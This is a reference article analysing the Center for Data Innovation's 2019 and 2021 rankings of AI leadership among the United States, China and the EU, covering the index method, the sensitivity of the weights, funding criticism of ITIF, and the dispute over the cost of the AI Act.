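# The Center for Data Innovation's "Who Is Winning the AI Race" rankings of the United States, China and the EU

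## Who made the rankings, and the debate they entered in 2019

In August 2019 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington and Brussels, published *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, which ranked the United States first in artificial intelligence (AI), China second and the European Union third. The center recalculated the rankings in a January 2021 update and got the same order.

Both reports combine rankings with policy advice, so it matters who was behind them. In 2019 the authors wanted the EU to reform its regulations so that companies could use more data for AI, China to put the quality of its research ahead of the quantity, and the United States to train more AI workers and admit more from abroad. In 2021 they warned more bluntly that the EU would probably stay behind both rivals unless it made its regulatory system "more innovation-friendly".

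### The Center, ITIF and the authors

The Center for Data Innovation (the Center) belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit think tank that Robert Atkinson founded in Washington in 2006. According to its *About the Center*, the Center has staff in Washington, London and Brussels and promotes policies that get the most benefit from data. One of ITIF's several other centers, the Aegis Project for Defending U.S. Tech Leadership, exists to oppose foreign measures that weaken American technology companies.

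In its statement of principles, ITIF calls innovation "almost always a force for good" and wants companies, including large ones, to compete under relatively few restrictions. It would rather see governments grow the economy than redistribute income. It also wants the state to fund research and skills and to help particular industries, so its position is not plain libertarianism. Anyone who had read these principles in 2019 could have guessed most of what the Center would recommend to Brussels. In September 2026, ITIF was still arguing for targeted safeguards on AI and against slowing its development.

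Daniel Castro, Michael McLaughlin and Eline Chivot wrote the 2019 report. Castro was the Center's director at the time, and ITIF's press release names McLaughlin, a research analyst there, as lead author. Castro and McLaughlin wrote the 2021 update without Chivot. Castro succeeded Atkinson as president of ITIF on May 4, 2026 (ITIF, 2026). ITIF's *Data Innovation* page lists him as president, but the Center's description of itself still names him as its head. Hodan Omaar, whom ITIF lists as a senior policy manager, wrote a 2024 ITIF report on China's progress in AI but is not credited on either ranking.

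### Three governments that wanted to lead

By the summer of 2019, the United States, China and the EU had all stated in writing that they intended to lead in AI or keep leading, so the Center did not invent the idea of a race between them.

China went first. Its State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017, and a group of specialists translated it into English within weeks (DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to pass 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion by 2030. The plan also lists China's weaknesses, including gaps in core algorithms, high-end chips and original theoretical work, and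 a supply of top AI talent that fell far short of demand.

The EU responded on December 7, 2018 with the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, in which the Commission and the member states set a target of €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment over the following decade. The Commission conceded that Europe was behind on private investment, citing estimates by the consultancy McKinsey for 2016 of €2.4 to 3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5 to 9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1 to 18.6 billion in North America. It still wrote in the plan's annex that Europe should become the "world-leading region" for "cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI".

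The European strategy relied heavily on the idea of "ethical" AI. The Commission described the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018, as the "anchor of trust" in the European market for data. It reasoned that people who trusted the rules would be more willing to share their data, especially health records, and that AI developers would benefit. The Center took nearly the opposite view. It saw access to data as one of the things holding Europe back, and the rules as part of the reason. Much of its later dispute with Brussels stems from this disagreement.

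In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859 on February 11, 2019. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), starts from the premise that the country already leads the world in AI research and deployment, and makes it federal policy to maintain that lead. It directed agencies to treat AI as a research priority, open more government data to researchers and look for ways to lower barriers to the technology's use. It set no budget. ITIF lists an AI order by Trump among its own successes and says it reflected the Center's calls for more federal support. ITIF gives no date for the order, but presumably means this one.

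Six months later Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot cited the Chinese and European ambitions as signs that China, the EU and the United States were now the main competitors for leadership in AI. They also defended the idea of an AI race, which some people reject because they think that innovation has only winners. They argued that countries whose companies fail to build good AI products lose market share, and that countries that invest too little in military AI put their security at risk. They allowed for exceptions such as scientific results and medical advances, which spread across borders. Their example was a system that American and Chinese researchers had built together, from the records of 600,000 Chinese patients, to diagnose common childhood illnesses.

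Race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that some countries win and others lose, was already common in official documents in 2019. The Center added a ranking of the United States, China and the EU.

### What a composite index is

The scoreboard is a composite index, a single score made by weighting many separate measurements, called indicators, and adding them up. The 2019 report has 30 indicators, from the number of AI researchers to the number of supercomputers, and their weights sum to 100 points. Policy work commonly uses such indices for competitiveness, sustainable development and much else. They are common enough that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Commission's research center wrote a technical manual for building them, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*.

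The appeal is obvious, since nobody can hold 30 columns of figures in their head. The trouble is that the world does not supply the weights. A small made-up index shows how much can hang on them. Take just two facts from the 2019 report. In 2017 Chinese researchers published 15,199 AI papers, EU researchers 14,776 and American researchers 10,287. In 2018 the United States had 10,295 authors at leading AI conferences, the EU 4,840 and China 2,525. Give each region its share of the three-way total on both counts, then combine the two shares under different weights:

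| Weight on papers / on conference authors | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 41.9 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| 80 / 20 | 32.1 | 34.8 | 33.1 |
| 95 / 5 | 27.2 | 36.2 | 36.6 |

The United States wins with the first set of weights, the EU with the second and China, narrowly, with the third. The data are the same in every row. All that has changed is an opinion about whether the volume of research matters more than a presence at the top conferences, and no measurement can settle that. (It is an extreme case. With 30 indicators, none worth more than 5 points, a change to any single weight does far less.)

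Choosing the indicators is also a judgment. An index with several measures of start-up funding will favor places with a lot of venture capital. One built around industrial robots or public research labs might rank places differently and be just as defensible.

*The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy* (Charles, 2022) includes a list of pros and cons from a 2005 technical report. According to that list, composite indices can make complicated matters easier to read, but a badly built or misread index can send a misleading policy message. Mazziotta (2024), of the Italian Institute of Statistics, adds that the choice of indicators and weights can become the subject of political dispute, and that people can misuse an index to support a policy they already favor if its construction is not transparent or lacks sound principles.

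The Center is reasonably transparent. It described the weights as "our assessment of their relative importance" and printed every one in an appendix, so readers who disagree can substitute their own. Publishing the weights doesn't show that the assessment was sound, and critics of ITIF would point to its donors as a reason to question it.

### Who pays for ITIF

In July 2026, ITIF's *Our Supporters* page listed about sixty donors who had given more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. They include Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, the AI developer Anthropic and the chipmakers Nvidia, Intel and TSMC, as well as drug companies, a railroad, Walmart, a handful of family foundations and one anonymous donor. The page gives no amounts, so it doesn't show whether technology companies pay for most of ITIF's work or a modest part of it. A list from 2026 also doesn't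 establish who funded ITIF in 2019. Some of ITIF's money has come from outside industry. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* page records a $100,000 grant in November 2020, two months before the updated ranking came out.

The companies also have people on ITIF's board. In July 2021 the board included public policy or government affairs staff from Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Google, according to a list from ITIF's website published in *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021), an article on the technology news site The Next Web. Amazon and Google still have staff on the board. According to their ITIF pages, *Shannon Kellogg* is a vice president of public policy at Amazon, and *Liza Getsinger* manages Google's relations with think tanks and advocacy groups.

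Just after the Center published an estimate of what the AI Act, then a draft EU law on AI, would cost the European economy, The Next Web told readers to take such warnings with a "Silicon Valley-sized grain of salt". Its article called the estimate's math cherry-picked but did not redo any of it, and relied mostly on the board list to make its case.

SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinational companies, published a more careful version in 2026. *Presenting the Big Tech Lobby Playbook* (Silva and Norigami, 2026) introduced a series of case studies on how the largest technology companies lobby governments. The European case study, *Innovation or irrelevance*, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million lobbying on EU technology rules in 2025. All five companies, or their parents, are on ITIF's donor list. SOMO claims that they also fund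 a network of think tanks and trade associations that repeat the same message, that regulation will cause stagnation and make Europe irrelevant. It names both ITIF and the Center as part of that network. A companion piece, *The United States*, describes the American version of the message as a "race to win" against China, in which any safeguard is treated as a hurdle.

The news outlet Follow the Money traced at least €115 million of roughly €350 million in think-tank funding in Brussels to American sources, according to a summary by The Good Lobby (2025), which campaigns for transparency in lobbying. The summary does not mention ITIF, and the total includes philanthropy as well as corporate money.

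In its reply to SOMO, ITIF called the suggestion that its funding compromised its work "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and an ad hominem attack. It denied that it would have reached different conclusions without the companies' money, and said that it had criticized major technology companies and backed reforms they disliked. The passage of the reply that SOMO prints includes no examples of such criticism or reforms.

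ITIF and SOMO can both be right. ITIF denies that donors change its conclusions. SOMO grants that a funded organization may sincerely believe its own analysis, but argues that companies choose to fund organizations whose analysis tends to suit them. If so, the money does not change what ITIF thinks, but helps it reach more people than a think tank with the opposite views and no such donors. This is a good reason to give little weight to agreement among a dozen Brussels think tanks, but a much weaker reason to doubt any particular table of figures.

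The Next Web and SOMO were criticizing other work by ITIF and the Center, on the AI Act, online advertising and the EU's competition rules for large platforms, not the rankings. To apply the charge to the 2019 and 2021 scores, a critic would have to show where bias entered them. It is unlikely to have entered through the raw counts, because most of them come from outside bodies such as the World Intellectual Property Organization and the publisher Elsevier, and others can check them. The Commission had also acknowledged Europe's poor showing on investment eight months before the Center did, so donors did not invent that finding.

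The authors themselves decided which 30 things to count, how many points each was worth, and how to get from a low European score to the advice that Europe should loosen its rules. A list of donors is a fair reason to look hard at those decisions, but it cannot show that any of them was wrong. Readers can at least test the weights directly, by changing them and seeing whether the order holds.

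## How the 2019 and 2021 scores were built

Both reports use the same scoring rule, and anyone with a calculator can check it. For each indicator, the Center for Data Innovation added up the figures for the three regions, worked out each region's share of that total, and multiplied the share by the indicator's weight:

score = weight × (region's figure ÷ sum of the three regions' figures)

The report's example is the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. In 2019 China had 219 of them, the United States 116 and the EU 92, for a total of 427. The indicator has a weight of 2, so China scores 2 × 219 ÷ 427, or 1.0 points. The United States scores 0.5 and the EU 0.4. The scores for all 30 indicators add up to the absolute score, which determines the headline ranking.

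The Center for Data Innovation found no comparable figures for four of the indicators, so it ranked the regions instead. First place earns half of an indicator's points, second place a third and third place a sixth. A ranked indicator worth 5 points therefore always splits into 2.5, 1.7 and 0.8, however large the real differences are.

These are the 2019 absolute scores by category:

| Category | Points available | China | EU | United States |
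|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 15 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Research | 15 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Development | 25 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 14.9 |
| Adoption | 10 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Data | 25 | 11.6 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Hardware | 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 32.3 | 23.5 | 44.2 |

(The American column adds up to 44.3. The difference is presumably rounding.)

Talent covers the number of AI researchers, how many of them are among the most cited, how many publish at leading conferences, and where those conference authors earned their doctorates. Research covers the number of AI papers, how often other researchers cite them, and what large software companies spend on research and development (R&D). Development covers venture capital, start-ups, takeovers and patents. Adoption has two indicators, one for companies that use AI and one for companies that are trying it out. Data has eight, including broadband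 subscriptions, mobile payments, health records and "regulatory barriers". Hardware covers chip companies and supercomputers.

Each indicator is worth 2 to 5 points. Start-ups, their funding and their takeovers account for 17 of the 25 points for development, and the United States scored 9.9 of those 17. Its 10.1-point lead over China in development is nearly as large as its overall lead of 11.9 points.

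A metric's effect on the scores depends on its weight and on whether it is an average or a total, because averages tend to vary less between countries. Citations per paper, relative to the world average, were 1.8 for the United States and 0.9 for China, which gave the United States a lead of 0.9 points at a weight of 4. Highly cited patents had a weight of only 3, but the United States had 28,031 and China 691, which gave the United States a lead of 2.6 points. The patent figure records where applicants filed, not where they are based, so a foreign company's American filing counts for the United States. "Who Is Winning the AI Race" acknowledges this and answers that most applicants file first in their home country.

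The Center had to estimate the EU's figure for at least nine of the 30 indicators. Those nine were worth 37 points in total. To estimate the number of AI researchers, for instance, it plotted papers against researchers for 14 countries, drew a line through the points, and read off the EU's value from its output of papers. The line fitted well (an R² of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect fit). A similar line for top researchers, based on ten countries, fitted much less well (0.56). That probably did little harm, because Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Spain alone had 5,111 top researchers, compared with 5,158 in the whole United States. The EU's adoption figures rest on much less evidence, so estimation is a bigger concern there.

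### What China's second place rests on

China came last in talent, research, and development, and beat the EU by one point in hardware. It placed second because of adoption and data, which supplied 19.3 of its 32.3 points. The EU got 6.7 points from the same two categories.

The adoption score starts from a survey by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). *Mind the (AI) Gap* (Duranton, Erlebach and Pauly, 2018) reports the results. BCG surveyed more than 2,700 managers online in September and October 2018, in Austria, China, France, Germany, Japan, Switzerland and the United States. The Chinese sample covered 500 companies. BCG accepted answers only from managers with at least a basic understanding of AI, which probably raised the figures in every country, by an unknown amount in each. It also counted a company as an active user only if its AI efforts had generally succeeded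 so far.

On that definition, 32% of Chinese companies had adopted AI, compared with 22% in the United States, 20% in France and Germany and 13% in Austria. A further 53% of Chinese companies were running pilot projects, compared with 29% in the United States and all three EU countries.

The BCG survey covered only three EU countries and left out Britain, which was still a member. The Center estimated an EU adoption rate of 18% by fitting another line, this time through three points, relating the share of companies that analyze big data to the share that have adopted AI. (The printed equation gives nearer 17%, perhaps because of rounding.) The same method could not work for pilot projects, because the three countries had identical rates. Instead, the Center cut the American rate of 29% by 12%, since McKinsey had found European firms about that far behind in big data and machine learning.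 The result, 25.5%, is lower than the rate in every EU country that BCG surveyed, but using 29% would have raised the EU's score by less than a tenth of a point.

The authors multiplied each percentage by the size of the region's labor force to get absolute figures. The 2019 report used the results without printing them, because the authors could not tell whether BCG's mix of small and large companies matched the real mix in each economy. The 2021 update printed them, giving 252 million workers in firms adopting AI in China, 44 million in the EU and 36 million in the United States. This method treats a share of companies as a share of workers, even though a bank with 50,000 employees and a workshop with ten each count as one company.

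The adoption score therefore mostly reflects population. The Center's per-worker figures imply a workforce of about 786 million in China, 249 million in the EU and 165 million in the United States. If companies in all three had adopted AI at the same rate, China would still have scored about 6.5 of the 10 points, compared with its actual score of 7.7. The United States finished behind the EU despite having a higher adoption rate.

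Size has a similar but smaller effect in the data category. China had 394 million fixed broadband subscriptions in 2018, compared with 176 million in the EU and 110 million in the United States, and received 2.3 of the 4 points. Per 100 people, China drops from first to last, with 28.0 subscriptions compared with 34.5 in the EU and 33.9 in the United States. China leads in mobile payments both in total and per person, since about 45% of people there used them, compared with 20% in the United States and an estimated 10% in the EU.

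The authors justified counting totals by arguing that, for some uses of data, the total number of people who take part is likely to matter more than the share. In drug development, for example, it is better to have the records of more patients than of a larger percentage of patients. They argued that the share matters for other uses, such as an app that infers traffic from the location of phones and needs a critical mass of drivers in one place. That seems right for data, and there is a case for totals in adoption too. The authors expected companies that use AI to create demand for domestic AI developers, and a bigger market means more demand.

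The data indicators count people who live in a region, not customers of the region's companies. "Who Is Winning the AI Race" notes that Facebook had more than 2 billion users, while WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payments app, had 1.1 billion. Facebook's foreign users add nothing to the American data score.

### Testing the order

The table below shows the 2019 ranking under different choices. The first and last rows are the Center's published results. The other rows are this reference's own calculations from the scores the Center printed.

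| 2019 scores | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score, as published | 44.2 | 32.3 | 23.5 |
| All six categories weighted equally | 42.9 | 34.3 | 22.9 |
| Without "regulatory barriers" | 42.5 | 29.8 | 22.7 |
| Without development | 29.3 | 27.5 | 18.2 |
| Without adoption | 43.2 | 24.6 | 22.2 |
| Without data | 36.1 | 20.7 | 18.1 |
| Without adoption and data | 35.1 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
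| Adoption and data adjusted for size, the rest absolute | 49.0 | 25.6 | 25.4 |
| Per-worker score, as published | 58.2 | 17.5 | 24.3 |

The United States ranks first in every row. Its lead over China is narrow only when development, its best category, is left out, and even then it is 1.8 points.

China's second place is much less secure, although the weights are not the main reason. Weighting all six categories equally widens China's lead over the EU, and dropping either adoption or data alone leaves China second. Putting the EU ahead by changing weights alone would require cutting adoption and data from a combined 35 points to about 10, with the other weights unchanged, which few people who think data matters for AI would accept.

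The choice between totals and rates does change the result. When adoption and data come from the size-adjusted tables and the other four categories stay absolute, China and the EU are 0.2 points apart. That is effectively a tie, since the Center's own text and table differ by 0.1 points on the EU's size-adjusted adoption score. Mixing the two kinds of measure is a little arbitrary, but it makes sense to measure how widely companies use AI as a rate and to count researchers or chip designers as totals.

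The per-worker score adjusts nearly everything for size. On this score, the EU beats China 24.3 to 17.5, and the American lead becomes very large. Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot reported this reversal in the summary on the first page, along with the absolute ranking, which put the EU third behind China.

The Center's policy views enter the score most directly through the "regulatory barriers" indicator, which carries the maximum weight of 5 points. The authors judged how far each region's laws restrict the collection and use of data, and put China first, the United States second and the EU last, chiefly because of the GDPR. China received 2.5 points, the United States 1.7 and the EU 0.8. China's first place rested partly on anecdotal evidence that its companies faced fewer restrictions in practice. Its national privacy standard was strict on paper, but the government did not legally enforce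 it.

Giving a region points for lighter rules and then using its low score to argue for lighter rules is somewhat circular, but here it has little effect on the results. "Who Is Winning the AI Race" reported that the order within the data category stays the same without the indicator, and the table shows that the overall order does too. Even if the indicator's ranking were reversed, with the EU first and China last, China would still lead the EU by 30.6 to 25.2. The decision that put the EU third was the labor-force multiplication.

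### The 2021 update

Castro and McLaughlin kept the same method for the January 2021 update. They refreshed 15 indicators and added one for how often people download a region's AI papers compared with similar papers worldwide. (Their methodology section calls the new indicator citation impact, which was already in the 2019 report, but an endnote and the appendix show that they meant downloads.) To keep the research total at 15 points, they reduced the weights for the number of papers, for citations and for the number of top software companies by R&D spending.

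The totals barely moved:

| | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score, 2019 | 44.2 | 32.3 | 23.5 |
| Absolute score, 2021 | 44.6 | 32.0 | 23.3 |
| Per-worker score, 2019 | 58.2 | 17.5 | 24.3 |
| Per-worker score, 2021 | 58.0 | 17.8 | 24.2 |

The results were stable partly because much of the data was the same. The 2021 edition reused all the talent and adoption data and several indicators in development, data and hardware. Of the 100 points in the 2021 score, 55 rest on figures carried over from 2019, including the BCG survey from autumn 2018. The second edition therefore confirms the first less strongly than the matching rankings might suggest. As in the first edition, China's lead over the EU depends on adoption and data. Without those two categories, the EU would have led China by 16.7 to 12.7.

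The American lead over China grew from 11.9 points to 12.6 in the 2021 update, even though Castro and McLaughlin reported that China had narrowed the gap with the United States, or extended its own lead, in more than half of the indicators they updated. This was possible because the score does not count every indicator equally.

The American lead over China grew mainly because of venture capital and private equity funding, an indicator worth 5 points. The 2019 report used combined funding for 2017 and 2018, when American AI companies raised an estimated $16.9 billion and Chinese ones $13.5 billion. The 2021 update used 2019 alone, when the figures were $14.3 billion and $5.6 billion. Under the scoring rule, the American lead on this indicator rose from 0.5 points to 1.9. That increase of 1.4 points is twice the growth in the overall lead, so China gained on the United States across the other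 indicators combined.

Even this was less of a collapse for China than it looks. Chinese companies raised $8.1 billion in 2017, more than American companies did, but over half of it came from four very large deals. They raised $5.4 billion in 2018 and slightly more in 2019. However, the comparison no longer included the exceptional 2017 total, and American funding had risen from $10.7 billion to $14.3 billion.

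China did gain in research, moving past the EU by 4.1 points to 3.7 and cutting the American lead from 4.0 points to 3.1. In 2018 its researchers published 24,929 AI papers, against 20,418 from the EU and 16,233 from the United States. The new download indicator, on which the United States scored 1.3 and China 1.2, also helped China a little. Of its 2 points, 1.5 came from the weights for citations and top software companies, where the United States was well ahead, and 0.5 from the weight for the number of papers, where China led. Under the old weights, the same figures would have given the United States a lead of about 3.4 points in research.

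The 2021 update still counted Britain as part of the EU, which it had left on January 31, 2020, so that readers could compare the two editions. The update acknowledged how much this helped the EU. British companies accounted for 57% of the EU's AI funding in 2019 and nearly 40% of its deals. Five of the EU's 14 companies designing AI chips were British, as were five of its 12 software companies in the world's top 100 for R&D spending.

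The update gives no total without Britain, and the published figures do not allow a full recalculation. Removing Britain would cut the EU's venture funding score from 0.7 points to 0.3. The EU would certainly have stayed third in the absolute ranking, but further behind. Leaving Britain out would also have weakened the best argument for the EU, that it does better than China on talent and development. The 2019 report counts 7,998 AI researchers in Britain, more than in any other EU country except Germany.

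### What neither report measured

Neither edition measures how capable a region's best AI models are or how much computing power developers used to train them. Later comparisons of AI standing rely heavily on both measures.

In the 2021 update, Castro and McLaughlin cited two signs of rapid progress in AI. The computing power used to train the largest AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and the creators of a 2018 test of language understanding had to replace it within a year because some systems had quickly matched human performance. Castro and McLaughlin did not compare the three regions on either measure.

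Two hardware indicators, worth 4 points together, cover the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which are ranked by general calculating speed whether or not anyone uses them for AI. Another indicator counts companies that design AI chips, giving a new start-up the same weight as Nvidia. In 2019 the United States had 55 of these companies, China had 26 and the EU had 12.

The index also omits government spending on AI research. "Who Is Winning the AI Race" says this spending would ideally have been included, but countries define AI research differently and some publish no figures. Company spending on AI research is also hard to isolate, so the index uses the entire R&D budgets of large software companies, including spending on products unrelated to AI.

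## The warnings against EU regulation, from the GDPR to the AI Act

The Center for Data Innovation's case against EU regulation starts with Article 5 of the GDPR, which lets organizations collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and only as much as those purposes require. In 2019 the Center argued that these two rules, purpose specification and data minimization, create an "artificial scarcity" of data. Companies often can't tell which data will be valuable until they have analyzed it, and much of the value comes from combining datasets gathered for other purposes. Purpose specification makes it hard to reuse old data, and data minimization makes it hard to collect new data that might prove useful.

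Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot accepted some privacy laws. They thought that a duty to report data breaches, for example, had little effect on how much data was available, and they asked Congress to pass a federal privacy law that didn't limit how companies use data.

The GDPR could plausibly have weakened European AI by reducing the data available to it, but the 2019 report doesn't estimate how much data was lost or how much worse European AI became as a result. The law covers only personal data, so it matters far more to an advertising company than to a manufacturer that trains a model on readings from its own machines.

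The case for ranking China as the least restrictive is even weaker. China was not enforcing its privacy standard, but the standard had much the same rules on purpose limitation and data minimization as the GDPR, and enforcement could start quickly. By the time the report came out, Chinese legislators were drafting a national privacy law, and regulators had announced a review of 1,000 mobile apps and threatened to revoke the licenses of businesses that mishandled data.

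Germany and France, which have about 30% of the EU's population, ban genetic tests sold directly to consumers. These bans, which are separate from the GDPR, are the report's clearest example of law reducing the supply of data. Americans had bought more than 15 million of these tests by 2017. The Center ranked the EU last for genetic data, largely because of the bans. It ranked China last for detailed maps, where a license requirement had left only 14 organizations able to map roads for self-driving cars.

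### What the Center asked the EU to do

Only four of the 2019 report's 21 recommendations for the EU concern regulation. Most of the others were for governments to spend money or build something. One was to pay about 100 top academic researchers €1 million a year each for five years to keep them at European universities. Others were to set up data trusts in health care and energy, increase funding for AI start-ups, and appoint a chief digital officer in every member state.

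The four on regulation were more contentious:

- The EU should amend the GDPR, which its lawmakers had written "before fully understanding AI".
- Competition authorities should accept that large digital companies are usually good for consumers. The report claimed that Airbus could not have been created under current competition rules.
- The Commission should override digital rules that individual member states adopt, and set up an office to speak for innovation whenever it drafts new ones.
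- The Commission should lead a discussion about replacing the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act before anyone has proved harm, with an "innovation principle" for AI.

In its January 2021 update, the Center for Data Innovation shifted its emphasis from particular laws to attitudes. It said the EU's "biggest challenge" was that many Europeans do not trust AI and want to constrain it. The Center cited a Commission white paper that listed opaque decisions, discrimination and intrusion into private life among the risks of AI. It gave such fears as one reason the GDPR exists.

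Besides predicting that the EU would stay third without friendlier rules, Castro and McLaughlin warned that American policymakers who propose banning facial recognition, or algorithms that screen job applicants, are in effect "paving the way for China to take the lead". The update offers no figures to support this. A ban on using a product at home shrinks its market, but companies can still develop it and sell it elsewhere, so the effect would depend on how much of the market the ban covered.

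### Whether regulation explains the gap

The ranking can't show whether regulation holds Europe back. Leaving aside the "regulatory barriers" indicator, the score shows that the EU is behind but not why. To establish that regulation is the cause, the Center would need evidence that Europe did worse after the EU introduced the rules, or worse than similar places without them.

The Center's own investment figures don't show damage from the GDPR. EU companies had raised less AI funding than American and Chinese ones in every year since 2016, two years before the law took effect. Between 2016 and 2019, EU funding grew from 13% to 22% of the American total. This doesn't prove that the GDPR was harmless, since investors knew it was coming and EU funding might have grown faster without it.

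Both reports also name other causes, some of them better supported than regulation. European start-ups struggle to raise large sums after the early stages. In 2018 about 70% of AI deals in the EU were seed or angel rounds, the small first investments in a company, compared with about 45% in the United States and China. Only 1% were Series C rounds, which fund more established companies, compared with 5% in the United States and 6% in China.

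Demand is also a problem, as American companies spend more than twice as much on business software as European ones, according to the 2021 update. The update describes Craft, a data company that started in London and moved its headquarters to San Francisco because venture capital was easier to find there. It also notes that the United States offers start-ups one large market with a single legal system and language. Researchers leave as well, and the update cites a 2019 study that found students were less likely to start a company after their professors had left teaching.

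Fragmented markets are partly a regulatory problem, but a different one from the problem the Center describes when it attacks the GDPR. Start-ups suffer when each member state has different rules, and a single EU law can reduce those differences even if it is strict. The Center accepted this logic when it asked the Commission to override national digital rules.

Later evidence is mixed. Martens (2024), in a policy brief for the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, reported that the EU attracted only 6% of the more than $35 billion invested in AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024. The EU did better at patents and at training researchers, but the results tended to flow to the United States. The Center had similarly described the EU in 2019 as having plenty of talent but too little AI business. Martens's proposed remedies include a larger and deeper European market for private equity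 and venture capital. The AI Act can hardly have caused the EU's low share of investment directly, because it came into force only in August 2024, though investors may have anticipated it.

Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for deep reform of digital law in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. He has said that the GDPR raised the cost of data for EU businesses by 20% relative to American ones. He has also called for suspending the AI Act's high-risk rules, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. A report on the GDPR's economic effects, summarized by the law firm Clifford Chance, found a measurable slowdown in venture investment and innovation in data-driven industries, along with higher formal standards of privacy. According to the summary, the new rights made companies more transparent but only partly made people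 better off.

So the Center was probably right that the GDPR raises costs for companies that depend on data. It is much harder to attribute the EU's third place in AI to those costs. A 20% rise in the price of one input could matter a lot to some companies, but it doesn't explain why European start-ups rarely reach a Series C round, or why American companies buy twice as much software.

### The €31 billion estimate

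The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI and applied most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, grade students or control access to financial services. Companies that make such systems would have to use suitable training data, keep detailed records, allow for human oversight and run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing and checking products.

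In July 2021 Benjamin Mueller, a senior policy analyst at the Center, estimated in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that the draft law would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He also estimated that a small company with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000.

The first figure comes from a three-step calculation. In 2021, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues published *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, produced for the Commission. It put the yearly cost of compliance for an average AI product at about €30,000, or roughly 17% of the investment, according to a summary by the legal information service DataGuidance. The Commission expected Europe's AI investment to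 reach about €65 billion a year by 2025, and 17% of that is €11 billion, almost exactly Mueller's figure. Adding up the years from 2021 to 2025 gives €31 billion, which implies total AI investment of about €182 billion.

The "almost 20%" seems to be the same 17%, rounded up. The news site Tech Monitor reported the predicted loss of investment as 20%, "or €10.9bn", which is also the compliance cost for 2025. If that report is right, Mueller assumed that every euro spent on compliance reduced AI investment by a euro, and the two headline figures are the same estimate in two forms. However, ITIF's summary of the study lists deterred investment in start-ups among the costs that it leaves out because nobody can quantify them.

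In September 2021 CEPS responded with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, which accused the Center of recompiling its numbers in a misleading way. It mainly objected that Mueller had applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the figure applies only to high-risk systems. The CEPS study assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%.

Mueller replied that the Commission's 10% was arbitrary. By his count, sectors making up 35% of the European economy were classed as high-risk, and regulators could add to the list later. CEPS and the Commission answered that the draft covered particular uses of AI, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covered only systems that assess students or decide who is admitted.

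CEPS has the better of this exchange, but the answer hardly matters for the €31 billion. Even Mueller's own 35% would bring the total down by almost two-thirds:

| Share of AI investment that bears the 17% cost | Cost in 2025 | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Mueller's estimate) | €10.9 billion | €31 billion |
| 35% (Mueller's share of the economy) | €3.8 billion | €10.9 billion |
| 15% (Commission, upper end) | €1.6 billion | €4.7 billion |
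| 10% (CEPS study) | €1.1 billion | €3.1 billion |
| 5% (Commission, lower end) | €0.5 billion | €1.6 billion |

The true cost would probably be lower than the figure in any given row, because the 17% applies to a company that meets none of the requirements already. CEPS pointed out that most companies test their products for accuracy anyway, since customers expect products to work. Mueller told Tech Monitor that if this were true, it would undermine the need for the law. The Commission replied that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to the goodwill of companies. Mueller had found a tension in the Commission's position, since a law that requires little beyond what companies already do will also change little. But that argument is about the law's benefits, and it doesn't make his estimate of the costs any more accurate.

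Mueller also wrongly attributed the 17% to the Commission's impact assessment. It came from the CEPS study, and CEPS noted that the page numbers he cited do not exist in the assessment. Meeri Haataja, who runs the Finnish company Saidot, and Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, made the same point. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, they explained that the Commission used the study as its main source but left out some categories of cost.

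The Commission itself estimated that compliance would add 6 to 10% to the cost of investing in high-risk systems, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The paper warned that the total could be higher, partly because the estimate ignored the transparency duties on other systems. In *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, Haataja and Bryson (2022) reported that, for a typical €170,000 project, the Commission expected the requirements to cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for an outside assessment where the law required one. They found most of these figures realistic, but warned that costs could become disproportionate if lawmakers required outside assessments for many more systems.

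### The €400,000 small business

The figure for small companies has a different origin. The CEPS study estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. CEPS suspected that Mueller had added the top of that range to the first year's maintenance, which gives €401,400.

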